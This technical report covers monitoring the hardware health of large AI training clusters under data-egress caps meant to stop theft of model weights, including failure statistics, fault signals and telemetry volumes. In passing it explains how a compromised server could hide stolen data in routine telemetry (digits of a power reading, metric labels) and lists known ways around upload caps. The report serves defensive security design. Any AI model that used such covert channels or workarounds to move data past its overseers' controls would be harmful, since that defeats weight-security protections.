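# Monitoring the hardware health of AI clusters when outbound data is restricted

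## What health telemetry is and why its way out of the building matters

Health telemetry is the stream of measurements and event reports that computers automatically send about their own condition, such as temperatures, power draw, fan speeds, counts of memory errors, and notices that a part has stopped. In the data centers that train and run large AI models, operators use it to find the broken part among thousands of working ones, and they often send it to dashboards or vendor services outside the building. Some of these data centers also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. One proposed defense is an egress limit, a hard cap on how much data can leave in a given time through the boundary, the physical and network edge where the cap applies. Any telemetry that doesn't fit under the cap has to stay inside.

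### The cluster and its slowest part

A GPU is a processor that does many calculations in parallel, and most large models train on GPUs. A server, or node, usually holds eight GPUs, and a cluster is hundreds or thousands of nodes that can work on a single job. GPUs within a node, or across a whole rack in newer designs, exchange data over NVLink, a connection made by the chip company NVIDIA. VentureBeat lists its speed as 1.8 terabytes per second per GPU for the Blackwell generation and 3.6 for its successor, Rubin. Data travels between nodes over InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing, or over fast Ethernet. At NVLink speeds, a terabyte of model weights passes from one GPU to another in about a second (author's arithmetic), so the size of the weights doesn't hinder anyone moving them until the weights reach the boundary.

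During training, each GPU computes on its own slice of the data, then all of them pool their results, and no GPU can begin the next step until the pooling ends. The job therefore runs at the speed of its slowest GPU. NVIDIA's *How to Choose Full-Stack Observability for NVIDIA AI Factories* describes a training job three days into its run. GPU utilization and the job queue look normal, but throughput has been low for six hours because the bit error rate on a single InfiniBand link has crept up. The link resends damaged data, which delays the GPU connected to it, and every other GPU waits. On a job of 8,000 GPUs, six hours at 10% below normal speed would waste 4,800 GPU-hours (author's arithmetic, on an assumed slowdown).

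Engineers call this a fail-slow fault. In a fail-stop fault, the part stops working altogether, as when a power supply dies, and the failure is easy to notice. Operators collect many different measurements because of faults like the drifting link. They would have missed it if they had monitored only the GPUs, and they would miss a GPU that is producing errors if they monitored only the network.

### One temperature reading, from chip to screen

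A sensor on each GPU measures the chip's temperature. The GPU's driver reads the sensor, and NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a program on the node, takes the value from the driver. Another program, the exporter, publishes it on a web page that other machines on the network can fetch. The sample output in NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* includes a temperature line with the metric's name, labels (the GPU's number, its unique identifier and the host's name) and the value, 61 degrees Celsius. The line is 122 characters long, and the temperature takes up two of them (author's count). The exporter's page also carries power draw, memory use and XID codes, the numbered fault reports that NVIDIA's GPU driver writes. By default, the exporter collects fresh values every 30 seconds.

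A central server, often running the open-source program Prometheus, then visits the page at a set interval and copies every current value. Each visit is called a scrape. According to Prometheus' *Overview*, the server timestamps each value, stores it locally, and runs rules over the stored data that can raise an alert. The successive temperatures of that GPU form a time series, which a dashboard program such as Grafana draws as a line on an engineer's screen. PromLabs' *System Architecture* explains that a scrape transfers only the current value, so the interval determines how detailed the record is. A spike that starts and ends between two scrapes is not recorded. One Facebook Research monitoring tool for GPU clusters collects data every 10 seconds by default.

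No part of this chain needs a connection outside the building. A Prometheus server works without remote storage or services. Readings leave the building because somebody has chosen to keep the database or the analysis elsewhere, for instance with Datadog, a commercial monitoring service that collects temperatures from the same exporter.

The reading above came through the host, meaning the node's main processor and operating system, which also run the training job. Nearly every server has a second path through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own firmware and usually its own network port. The BMC keeps running when the host crashes. Monitoring software queries it through two standard interfaces, IPMI and the newer Redfish, for the state of the fans, power supplies and chassis. NVIDIA recommends using both paths on every node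 and warns that its GPU tools do not replace the BMC's data.

The two paths also differ in security. An intruder who controls the host's operating system can falsify any number the exporter publishes. The BMC's numbers come from another processor, which the intruder would have to take over separately. But data could also leave through the BMC's network port, so an egress limit that doesn't cover that port is largely ineffective.

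### Why a cap on outbound bits protects weights

Model weights are unusually large compared with other data worth stealing. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) notes that current models can have trillions of parameters, which take up terabytes, and that a thief would have to either carry the weights out of the data center on a drive or send them over its internet connection.

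*Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising* (Greenblatt, 2024), by a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, was an early statement of what this means for defense. It proposed capping the total amount of data that a model's servers can upload. Stealing the weights over the network requires sending them across the boundary, so if a device that the servers cannot reconfigure limits the upload rate, the theft takes at least as long as the size of the weights divided by that rate. This holds even if an attacker controls every server. The cap would not protect source code or a dissident's emails, which are small enough to leave in moments.

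In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the same essay under another title, Greenblatt put about 25% on upload limits being a relatively cheap way to leave thieves with only physical attacks, and about 60% on their being a useful line of defense even without strong guarantees. He wrote that he was not a security expert. He also listed ways around the cap: an intruder can compress the weights by some constant factor, train a smaller copy of the model inside the data center and steal that, or use the model inside the data center without removing it. The cap protects only large amounts of data. A 256-bit encryption key would fit under any cap that still let a data center operate, and RAND, the policy research institute, warns that algorithmic insights, the methods that make training more efficient, can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as conversations.

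The idea has since reached a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published in preliminary form in March 2026. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels in a 2024 RAND report, and it describes a site that could plausibly thwart the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. The draft is written for attackers with the strength of a thousand experts, years of time and budgets of up to a billion dollars. It puts every machine that can read the protected weights into a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of a larger secure network. Each enclave is confined to one physical facility.

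The draft's egress limit is control SC-7(10), which takes its number and base text from a US government catalog of security controls. The catalog contains a general requirement to prevent exfiltration, and Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on the bandwidth out of each enclave. Hardware enforces this limit, so it holds "even if attempts go undetected". Transfers too large for the limit must go on encrypted physical media.

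All of this assumes that the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, as the draft openly states. A site where that is false needs other controls. The draft gives no figure for the cap and lists the specific thresholds among its open questions.

For a public AI service, the assumption is not obviously safe. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) puts the traffic in and out of such a service at often hundreds of gigabytes per day, so a volume equal to a one-terabyte model can pass within days (author's arithmetic). The Alignment Forum's version of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* now opens with a concession that a trend toward smaller models had made the strategy somewhat less compelling. Shrinking the outputs could make the assumption safer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg,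 Carrell et al., 2026) compressed model answers to about 3% of their size by asking the model for a terse rewrite and then encoding it efficiently. Fewer answers also need to reach the public when a lab's models do research in-house, which is a primary use case in the SL5 draft.

That makes the assumption easier to accept for weights and answers. It also makes telemetry more conspicuous, because unreduced health data would take a larger share of the outbound budget as the legitimate output shrinks.

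### Two boundaries

The SL5 design restricts outbound data at two boundaries. The inner boundary surrounds the Weight Enclave, and data may cross it into the wider secure network up to the hardware cap. The outer boundary surrounds the whole secure network, where control SC-7 prohibits any connection to external networks, at any data rate. Greenblatt had sketched a similar nested design, with an inner data center for the weights, an intermediate one for approved researchers and an outer one facing users, and with limits on uploads at each step outward.

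An operator may allow telemetry to cross the first boundary but not the second. A temperature reading sent from the enclave to a monitoring server in the wider network uses some of the capped bandwidth but breaks no rule. Sending the same reading to a vendor's cloud is forbidden, whatever its size.

This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the secure network can span more than one building. Thiergart and colleagues allow it to include remote offices (San Francisco is their example), joined by encrypted links, as long as every location meets the same physical requirements. An engineer in such an office could watch the dashboards without sending any readings to an outside service. Forwarding a graph to the manufacturer, however, would take data out of the secure network. A site held to a less demanding standard than SL5 might permit a narrow link at the outer boundary, and its designers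 would then have to decide what may be sent over it.

The draft also recommends saving bandwidth at the inner boundary by putting systems that need large volumes of data inside the enclave, or by processing results there before they leave. Its examples concern model output, such as stripping the reasoning text from an answer, but the advice applies equally to a database of GPU temperatures.

### Why telemetry is a hard case

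Greenblatt expected the upload cable to carry some traffic besides model outputs, such as remote logins, and thought this manageable because it "can be tiny in aggregate". That may be true of logins, but every node sends telemetry continuously, even when nothing is wrong, and the volume grows with each machine and metric the operator adds. Readings are sent automatically, so no one has a chance to review each one and refuse to send it.

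Hardly anybody reads the telemetry afterwards either, so it lacks a protection that Greenblatt saw for model outputs. An attacker who hides weights in a chatbot's answers has to alter the text, and users notice when it gets worse. In the NVIDIA sample, the same GPU's power draw is 409.692 watts. If malicious software replaced the three digits after the decimal point with its own, the line on the dashboard would look the same, but each reading would carry about 10 bits of stolen data, since three digits allow 1,000 combinations. Leaking a 256-bit key would take 26 readings (author's arithmetic).

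Even absurd values would not stand out much. Elsewhere in the same documentation, a GPU's memory temperature is given as 9,223,372,036,854,775,794 degrees, which is DCGM's code for a measurement that the card does not support. The labels can hold even more data. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* lists error messages, container names and job identifiers among them, and an intruder on the host could write nearly anything into those.

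A trusted machine can check a model's answer by rerunning the model and testing whether the answer fits, because the answer follows closely from the prompt, the weights and a random seed. Rinberg and colleagues used this check in a 2025 paper, and on one model of 30 billion parameters it cut the information that an attacker could hide to under 0.5%. The check doesn't work for telemetry, because a past temperature reading can't be reproduced.

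This is serious because the telemetry comes from the same servers that the argument for an egress limit assumes an attacker fully controls. Their health reports are therefore no more trustworthy than anything else they send. A designer has to count every outbound bit of telemetry as a bit the attacker can use, however routine the field.

Whether a site can have both a strict cap and a healthy cluster depends on three questions. How much health data must still leave if the people and programs that need the detail work inside the boundary? Can machines inside the boundary reduce that data to a summary record, a small report in a fixed format? Can the site send the record at a fixed rate, the same number of bits every second whatever happens in the cluster, so that neither its length nor its timing can carry a message?

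## Listing the faults that must be caught and the signals that reveal them

The least health data a site can send out depends on which faults the people and programs inside it must catch. A designer therefore starts by listing the faults and recording how often each one occurs, which measurement shows it, how soon somebody has to act, and whose job that is.

### How often something breaks

Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3, the usual reference point, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts that hardware caused 78% of them. GPU faults, including NVLink errors, accounted for 30.1% of all interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 17.2%.

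Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, by Alexander Erben and Ege Erdil, converts Meta's failure count into a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. The estimate relies on Meta's count, so it adds no independent evidence.

Meta published newer figures in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs. That is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours (author's arithmetic, at eight GPUs per server), a clear improvement on Llama 3. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper reports one failure every 18 minutes, but scaling up the smaller job's rate gives one every 50 minutes (author's arithmetic). Either each GPU fails more often in a larger cluster or the two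 figures count different events.

Some estimates of failure rates are clearly too high. *MCCL* (2026) cites one in which each link between a network card and a switch lasts five years on average, so a 100,000-GPU job breaks within half an hour. At that rate, link failures alone would have stopped Meta's 32,000-GPU job about every 80 minutes, nearly twice as often as it stopped for all causes combined (author's arithmetic).

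Reported failure rates on smaller clusters differ by a factor of about ten. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, reports hardware problems almost every week, or about one per 80,000 GPU-hours. *GPUAlert* (Agarwal and Ekbal, 2026) cites an average of 7.9 hours to the first failure of a 1,024-GPU job on Meta's older A100 GPUs, or about one per 8,000 GPU-hours. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, these rates imply between 3 and 30 failures a day (author's arithmetic). Even 30 is very few compared with the number of readings, since recording one temperature per GPU every 30 seconds produces 29 million values a day.

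### XID codes and what they miss

Many GPU faults first appear as an XID code in the node's system log. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* gives an example with the GPU's address, the code 79, and the words "GPU has fallen off the bus". The bus is PCIe, which connects the GPU to the node's main processor.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study by the cluster-management software company Lablup, lists the error codes that appeared on one cluster and the response NVIDIA assigns to each.

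| XID code | Meaning | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | A program tried to use a GPU memory address it cannot reach | Restart the job |
| 43 | The GPU stopped processing a program's work | Restart the job |
| 94 | Uncorrectable memory error, contained | Restart the job |
| 119 | The GPU's internal control processor did not answer in time | Reset the GPU |
| 145, 149 | NVLink errors | Reset the GPU |
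| 79 | The GPU has fallen off the bus | Reboot the node, or stop and call support |

The last row has two answers because Lablup gives a reboot in its list of codes and a call to the operators in its later proposals. An older NVIDIA list adds several codes that a monitoring system should detect: 48 for a double-bit memory error, 63 and 64 for memory that the GPU has taken out of use, 74 for an NVLink error, and 95 for a memory error that the GPU could not contain.

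A code alone may not be enough to decide what to do. NVIDIA tells operators to keep the whole message with its timestamp, the accompanying codes, the GPU model and the driver version. Its catalog has an ordered set of rules for combinations of codes, and one code from a combination is not enough to match a rule. For codes 144 to 150, operators must also decode a subcode and a pattern of bits, whose layout depends on the driver version. Sending only the code number off-site would discard most of this information. However, the catalog is a downloadable spreadsheet, so a site can bring in a copy and look up codes locally.

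Lablup's study also shows how many failures XID codes miss. The cluster trained a 102-billion-parameter model in late 2025 as part of a Korean government project. It had 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs across 63 nodes, with 60 nodes for training and three as spares. Lablup counted 21 failures over 55 days of metrics. An XID code identified the node and time of 10 of them. Of the other 11, three were GPU hardware failures that produced no code, four were fail-slow events and four were unexplained.

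XID codes cover about the same proportion of failures on a much larger cluster. Lablup reproduces the failure shares that ByteDance found on roughly 1,500 nodes and matches some of the categories to XID codes. The matched categories are memory errors (38.9%), GPU execution errors (7.7%), GPUs that detached from the host (2.0%) and NVLink errors (1.7%), which total 50.3% (author's arithmetic). The other half includes faults that never produce a code, such as those in network cards and optical cables, which work outside the GPU driver. A PCIe link that has dropped to a lower speed also produces no code and shows up only as lost bandwidth.

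### How soon to act, and who acts

The deadline for catching a fault depends mostly on whether the job has stopped. Training software regularly saves its progress as a checkpoint, and after a failure the job normally restarts from the last one. Every GPU is idle until the job restarts, so a ten-minute stop on 16,384 GPUs wastes about 2,700 GPU-hours (author's arithmetic). Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left only 44% of the time for training, until they changed the software so that only the affected group of GPUs had to restart.

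A slowdown allows more time to respond than a stop does, because a job running 10% slow takes 100 minutes to lose as much work as a ten-minute stop. *MCCL* reports that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, so at that severity a restart would often lose more time than it saved (author's arithmetic). *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that takes a similar approach. It waits for the next checkpoint when a node slows the job by about 10%, and immediately restarts the job on a replacement node when the loss reaches 20%. Apart from those two thresholds, the deadlines below are the author's judgement.

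| Fault | Signal | How soon | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrectable GPU memory error | XID 48, 94 or 95; count of uncorrectable row remappings | At once | Scheduler restarts the job; technician replaces a GPU that keeps failing |
| Corrected GPU memory errors | Rising count of corrected row remappings | Days | Engineer plans a replacement |
| GPU off the bus | XID 79; bus error in the server maker's log; missing GPU metrics | At once | Scheduler moves the job to a spare node; technician power-cycles the server |
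| NVLink fault | XID 74 or 144–150 | At once | Software resets the GPU; technician if it recurs |
| Network card or optical cable | Retransmissions, link resets, traffic per card | At once if the job stops, otherwise next checkpoint | Network engineer |
| Overheating and throttling | Temperature, clock frequency and power draw against other nodes | Next checkpoint, sooner if severe | Scheduler withdraws the node; cooling or power staff |
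| Fail-slow node | Time per training step, then comparison with other nodes | Next checkpoint at about 10%, at once at 20% | Scheduler replaces the node; engineer tests it |
| Storage stall | Time that requests spend in the queue; idle GPUs during loading | Within the hour | Storage and model teams together |
| Silent data corruption | Invalid numbers in training; bad model evaluations; repeated runs that disagree | On suspicion | Training engineers |

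Faults in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are now the most frequent cause of interruptions in Meta's data, at 22.9%. GPU memory carries an error-correcting code, extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit. The hardware cannot repair several bits that flip at once. If the GPU confines the damage, it reports XID 94, and one program crashes but the GPU stays usable. The GPU can also remap a defective row of memory cells, replacing it with a spare. After eight remappings for uncorrectable errors in one bank of memory, the GPU raises a failure flag and needs replacing.

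It is unclear how often a restart is enough. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study with 256 GPUs in which it resolved 73%. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many of these failures needed vendor repair. The restart figures are too far apart for a site to plan its repair staff or spares, so it will have to keep its own count of how often restarts work.

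**The bus and NVLink.** Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support page for one of its GPU servers, lists retimers, chips that refresh the signal on the PCIe connection, as a common cause of missing GPUs. The GPUs may come back after mains power is cut, and next time a different slot may be empty. A software restart isn't enough, so cutting the power takes a technician or a remotely switched outlet. NVLink errors were involved in six of the 10 failures that Lablup located by XID code but make up only 1.7% in ByteDance's data. Ten cases are too few to attribute the difference to the newer hardware, and Lablup itself points to differences in monitoring, workload and observation period.

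A dead network card can go unnoticed. Each GPU normally has its own card, but NCCL, the NVIDIA library that moves data between GPUs, will reroute traffic through another GPU's card without raising an alarm. In a case at Amazon, one card carried double its usual traffic and each training step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4. A short connectivity test would have passed, but comparing the traffic on all eight cards would have shown that one was idle and another overloaded.

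**Heat and power.** Overheating rarely stops a job. Of the 678 interruptions Salpekar and colleagues list, cooling and thermal contact account for three (author's arithmetic). Heat slows the job down instead, because the chip lowers its clock frequency to prevent damage. Liu and colleagues recorded one GPU running at 1.93 GHz at 50°C and another at 1.38 GHz at 77°C, 28% slower (author's arithmetic). Their nodes with faulty power delivery were harder to spot because utilization and clock frequency looked normal. The only sign was a power draw 10–15% below the cluster average.

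**Fail-slow nodes.** Lablup did not record the time per training step, so its operators noticed slow nodes only when one training session ran slower than another. Salpekar and colleagues use a more direct signal, the total time each GPU spends pooling its results with the others. The GPU with the lowest total is usually the slow one, because it arrives last and never has to wait. But not every slow job has a broken part. Lablup cites one study in which 42.5% of jobs had stragglers, mostly because of unevenly divided work and pauses in the software. A monitoring system that treated every straggler as a hardware fault would send healthy nodes for repair.

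**Storage.** When Lablup's cluster first ran with all 60 nodes, loading the data took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. Tests on two to four nodes had shown nothing wrong, and each node's storage traffic looked normal. The model's software was supposed to read large continuous files, but the storage system received many small scattered requests. Engineers found this by placing application, scheduler, network and storage metrics on one timeline, and their fixes cut the loading time to under eight minutes.

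**Silent data corruption** occurs when a GPU computes wrong results without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that it caused six interruptions during Llama 3 training and cites Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini. In Meta's newer data, it caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines after searches lasting from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million, which no temperature reading or error counter would have shown. Meta's engineers now run the same training task repeatedly on a single server and look for results that differ.

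### Failures without a warning sign

The signals described so far mostly reveal a fault only after it has happened. Lablup and a group in Göttingen both looked for earlier warning signs, which would give a job time to save its progress and leave the node before the fault.

For each of the 10 failures it had located, Lablup compared the faulty node with the 59 healthy nodes doing the same work. The cluster collected 751 metrics, and the analysis used about 305 of them. No metric stood out consistently across the failure types. Even when the same node had the same NVLink failure twice, different metrics gave the strongest signal each time.

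Many of the signals were also consequences of the failure. On one node, the number of interrupts (requests from devices for the main processor's attention) fell from about 300,000 per half minute to between 70,000 and 100,000, and the number of running processes dropped to zero. Both changes came when the XID code appeared, since a disconnected GPU sends no more interrupts. On another node, a memory error coincided with a surge in the file server's response times. These measurements help find the broken machine among 60, but they don't predict the failure. The study is also retrospective, so nobody knows how many false alarms the same comparison would raise in daily use.

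The best candidate for an early warning came from a GPU outside those 10 cases. It accumulated corrected memory-row remappings over about 55 days. The count rose slowly until late October, then jumped by more than 200 within a week, and eventually reached 254. The GPU never produced an XID code or an uncorrectable remapping, but technicians replaced it on November 17 because the host no longer recognized it. One GPU doesn't refute NVIDIA's advice that operators can ignore corrected errors, and Lablup does not prove that the memory caused the disappearance. But storing the counter takes few resources, and an alert on its rate of increase would have come well before the loss.

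*When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines seven incidents in which GPUs fell off the bus at GWDG, a research computing center in Göttingen. The incidents were selected from an operators' log covering January 2025 to early February 2026. Complete data existed for five of them, all on two nodes. Temperature, power and utilization generally stayed normal until the event, when some or all of the GPU metrics disappeared, although one incident followed some temperature and utilization activity.

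The sample is small, and its readings were ten minutes apart, too far to catch a five-minute warning reliably. The log gave only the day of each incident, so the researchers used the collapse in telemetry to set the exact time. The disappearance of the metrics at that time is therefore not a finding. The earlier readings showed little, which is more informative but still weak evidence given the gaps between readings.

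An alert for temperatures above a limit never fires when a GPU's temperature readings stop arriving. The exporter may keep publishing values for the node's remaining GPUs, so the node still appears to be working. Monitoring software therefore has to compare the number of GPUs reporting with the number expected and raise an alarm when one is missing. Silence on the outbound link that carries the summary record is ambiguous in the same way. GWDG already ran a separate health check every 30 minutes, but in June 2025 it caught one GPU detachment many hours after the metrics had disappeared.

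Bidollahkhani and colleagues also tested whether extra signals bring earlier alarms. They gave detection software either 17 features based on GPU readings or 81 that also included the operating system's measurements and the condition of the scrapes, and allowed both versions the same number of alerts. The best detector using the combined signals raised its alarm 70 minutes early on average, but its median lead was 15 minutes, compared with zero for the detectors that used GPU readings alone. The events in this test were periods of unusual temperature, not confirmed failures, so the results support combining signals but don't show that a detachment can be predicted.

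### Why a few exported metrics are not enough

The Lablup results are strong evidence against handling an egress limit by sending a handful of metrics to an outside dashboard and discarding the rest. A site that exported only XID codes would have located 10 of the 21 failures. Adding GPU temperatures and power would not have captured the interrupt counts or the file-server delays, which come from the operating system. Those counts and delays could be interpreted only by comparing them with readings from 59 other nodes at the same moment, so an outside analyst would need them from the whole cluster.

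A fixed list also goes out of date. Faulty GPU computation was once the main cause of interruptions at Meta but now ranks fourth, while PCIe device faults have risen from a negligible share to 18.0%, partly because of a firmware bug in storage drives. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found that the mix of recorded failures also kept changing on Meta's research clusters, as each new health check exposed failures that had not been counted before. Engineers investigating a new kind of fault need measurements that nobody thought important when the fault began.

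Amazon's system is the best argument for a short list of signals. It monitors little more than temperature, clock frequency, power draw, network errors and throughput, with the time per training step as its main signal, and it misses only 7.8% of slow nodes. But it compares every node with its peers, which requires readings from the whole job. It also wrongly flags 12.4% of healthy nodes, which is tolerable because it then runs further tests on the suspect machines. An outside dashboard that received the same few metrics would need a full feed from the cluster to make the comparisons and a way to run commands on the nodes to do the tests.

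The raw data should therefore stay inside the boundary, in a database that the analysis programs can search in full. Storing it is easy, since Lablup's 55 days of data came to about 126 gigabytes. Giving engineers from other companies access is harder. Five companies, including NVIDIA and the storage supplier VAST Data, shared Lablup's monitoring data, and engineers from several of them worked together on the eight-hour loading problem. Under a strict boundary, those engineers would have to work inside it to use the data.

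## Measuring how much telemetry a cluster produces

Keeping the raw data inside the boundary takes it off the outbound link, but a designer still needs to know how much of it there is. The figure determines the size of the internal database and how far programs inside must shrink the data before any of it leaves. For the metrics that exporters publish, the rate follows from four quantities:

**bytes per second = nodes × time series per node × bytes per sample ÷ scrape interval in seconds**

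A sample is one reading of one time series. Logs, traces and memory dumps don't follow the formula, because their size depends on what the machines are doing.

### The four terms

The node count should include everything that reports, so storage servers, network switches and cooling units belong in it along with the GPU servers.

The number of time series per node is easy to underestimate, because each combination of a metric's name and its labels is a separate series. Google Cloud's managed monitoring package collects 21 metrics from each GPU, including temperature, power draw, clock frequency and NVLink traffic. A node with eight GPUs therefore produces 168 series, not counting those for the main processor, disks or network. The 21 metrics don't include XID codes or memory error counts, so a site would have to add those. Counters for individual links also add up, and on Lablup's nodes,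 which have eight InfiniBand ports each, ten counters per port would add 80 series per node.

Labels that identify a job add new series to the database without increasing the number of samples per second. Google's package, for example, attaches the name of the container using the GPU. When a new job starts, the name changes, and the database starts a new set of series as the old ones stop, so the sample rate stays the same. But the database's index grows with every job, and the labels make each reading longer in any format that repeats them.

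The data rate is inversely proportional to the scrape interval, so scraping every second instead of every 30 seconds produces 30 times as much data.

The number of bytes per sample depends on the format. The temperature line in NVIDIA's sample output takes 122 bytes as text. The same reading takes 16 bytes as plain binary numbers, eight for the time and eight for the value, and compression reduces it further. The table applies the formula to Google's 21 metrics for each of 100,000 GPUs on 12,500 nodes, scraped every 30 seconds, which comes to 70,000 samples per second (all totals are this report's own calculations).

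| Format | Bytes per sample | Whole cluster, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Text line with labels | 122 | 738 GB |
| Plain binary time and value | 16 | 97 GB |
| Compressed live stream, at Summit's ratio | 2.2 | 13 GB |
| Compressed archive, at Summit's ratio | 0.6 | 3.6 GB |

The same readings differ in size by a factor of 200 between the first and last rows, so a figure for telemetry volume means little unless the format is given.

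### How compression shrinks a sample

Time-series databases save space because most readings are predictable. If scrapes arrive 30 seconds apart, the database can record only how far each one deviates from that schedule, which is usually zero. It can compress values in a similar way, so ten consecutive GPU readings of 61 degrees take up little more space than one. It also needs to store the labels only once per series.

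The last two rows of the table rely on measurements from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States with 4,626 nodes and 27,756 NVIDIA GPUs. Shin, Oles and colleagues collected about 100 power and temperature metrics from every node every second throughout 2020 (*Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer*, 2021). The readings came from each node's baseboard management controller over a separate management network, so collecting them didn't slow the jobs. Lossless compression reduced the total of 460,000 metrics per second to 1 MB/s, or 2.2 bytes per metric (author's arithmetic).

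The paper also gives the year's data as 8.5 TB on disk, but a stream of 1 MB/s would accumulate more than 31 TB in a year. The most likely explanation is that 1 MB/s was the rate of the live stream and 8.5 TB is the size after further compression. The paper's system diagram shows another compression step between the live stream and the file system, and its list of datasets marks the 8.5 TB as compressed. The archive would then have grown at an average of 0.27 MB/s, or 0.6 bytes per metric.

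The archive's 134 billion rows fit this, since they equal about 92% of the number of nodes multiplied by the number of seconds in 2020. Each row therefore seems to hold all of one node's readings for one second, in about 63 bytes (author's arithmetic). The paper doesn't explain the gap between its two totals, so this is an inference. The 1 MB/s figure is better for sizing a link, because compressing hours of data together, as an archive can, would delay live data too long.

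Other clusters may not reach even that ratio. Summit's readings were one second apart, and temperatures change less in one second than in 30, so less frequent readings are harder to compress. Traffic counters are also less predictable than temperatures. Compression probably works worst during a large failure, when many readings change at once. Encrypted or already compressed data looks random and compresses badly, so an intruder who hid stolen data in the readings in either form would make the compressed stream larger.

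### From 504 GPUs to 100,000

The 126 GB that Lablup's cluster produced in 55 days was uncompressed. It came from four exporters on each of the 63 nodes, scraped every 30 seconds, which covered the GPUs, the operating system, chassis-level power and the job scheduler. The author's arithmetic gives the following rates:

- 2.3 GB per day for the whole cluster, or 212 kbit/s
- 4.5 MB per GPU per day
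- 12.6 kB per node per scrape

Multiplying the per-GPU figure by 100,000 gives about 455 GB per day, or 42 Mbit/s. A home broadband connection could carry that.

The estimate of 12.6 kB per scrape may be too low. At 16 bytes per sample, it amounts to only about 790 time series per node. With 751 metrics, and each per-GPU metric producing eight series per node, the true number should be in the thousands. Perhaps Lablup's "uncompressed" data already used fewer than 16 bytes per sample, or many of the metrics existed on only a few machines. A 100,000-GPU cluster with 5,000 series per node, at 16 bytes per sample, would produce 2.9 TB per day (author's arithmetic on an assumed series count).

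*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) collected GPU, host and job measurements every second on an academic cluster, and its compressed logs took up 20–100 MB per server per day. At that rate, 12,500 such servers would produce 250 GB to 1.25 TB of compressed logs per day (author's arithmetic). This is similar to the previous estimate because compression roughly offsets the more frequent sampling.

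Design estimates can be much higher. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assumes 10,000 measurement channels for every 100 kW of equipment, each read one to ten times per second at 4–8 bytes per reading, which gives 35–690 GB per megawatt per day. Assuming 100,000 GPUs draw 150 MW, they would produce between 5 and 100 TB per day. Most of the difference from Lablup's figure comes from sampling 30 to 300 times as often.

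Scaling Lablup's figure by GPU count gives only a first estimate for other reasons too. None of its four exporters covers network switches, and larger clusters need more layers of switches, so the number of switch ports grows faster than the number of nodes. Scheduler metrics depend more on the number of jobs than on the number of GPUs. Operators also change what they collect as a cluster grows, usually by sampling less often when the volume becomes a problem. The estimate is good enough to choose between a 1 Mbit/s link and a 100 Mbit/s link, but not to set a cap.

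### Logs, traces, profiles and dumps

Engineers diagnose faults using metrics and other kinds of health data. The table compares the sizes of these data, using measurements where they exist. The author calculated the last two columns by scaling each figure in proportion to the number of GPUs.

| Data | Measured on | Per GPU per day | 100,000 GPUs, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU error log | Summit | 5 bytes | 0.5 MB |
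| System log | Summit | 3 MB | 300 GB |
| Metrics every 30 seconds | Lablup | 4.5 MB | 455 GB |
| Communication traces | ByteDance, 10,000 GPUs | 300 MB | 30 TB |
| Summaries of profiles | Estimate for 10,000 GPUs | 390 MB | 39 TB |
| Full profiles, recorded continuously | Estimate for 10,000 GPUs | 1.4 TB | 137 PB |

Summit's GPU error log, which holds its XID codes, has 256,000 entries for the whole of 2020 and takes up 50 MB. The general system log, in which every program on a node can write text, is far larger. *STREAM* (Adamson, Osborne and colleagues) measured an average of 945 KiB/s from Summit's, or 84 GB per day. Log volume is hard to predict from the size of a machine because it depends on how much each program writes. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Navigating Exascale Operational Data Analytics* (Shin, Osborne and colleagues), puts system logs and events at only 8.64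 GB per day.

**Communication traces** record the operations in which GPUs pool their results. *Mycroft* (2025) describes ByteDance's tracing system, which logs the start, end and size of each operation, as well as its progress at intervals such as 100 milliseconds. Each node writes to a fixed 512 MB buffer, and a separate program uploads the contents to a database. A job on 10,000 GPUs produces about 3 TB of traces per day, which ByteDance keeps for one day.

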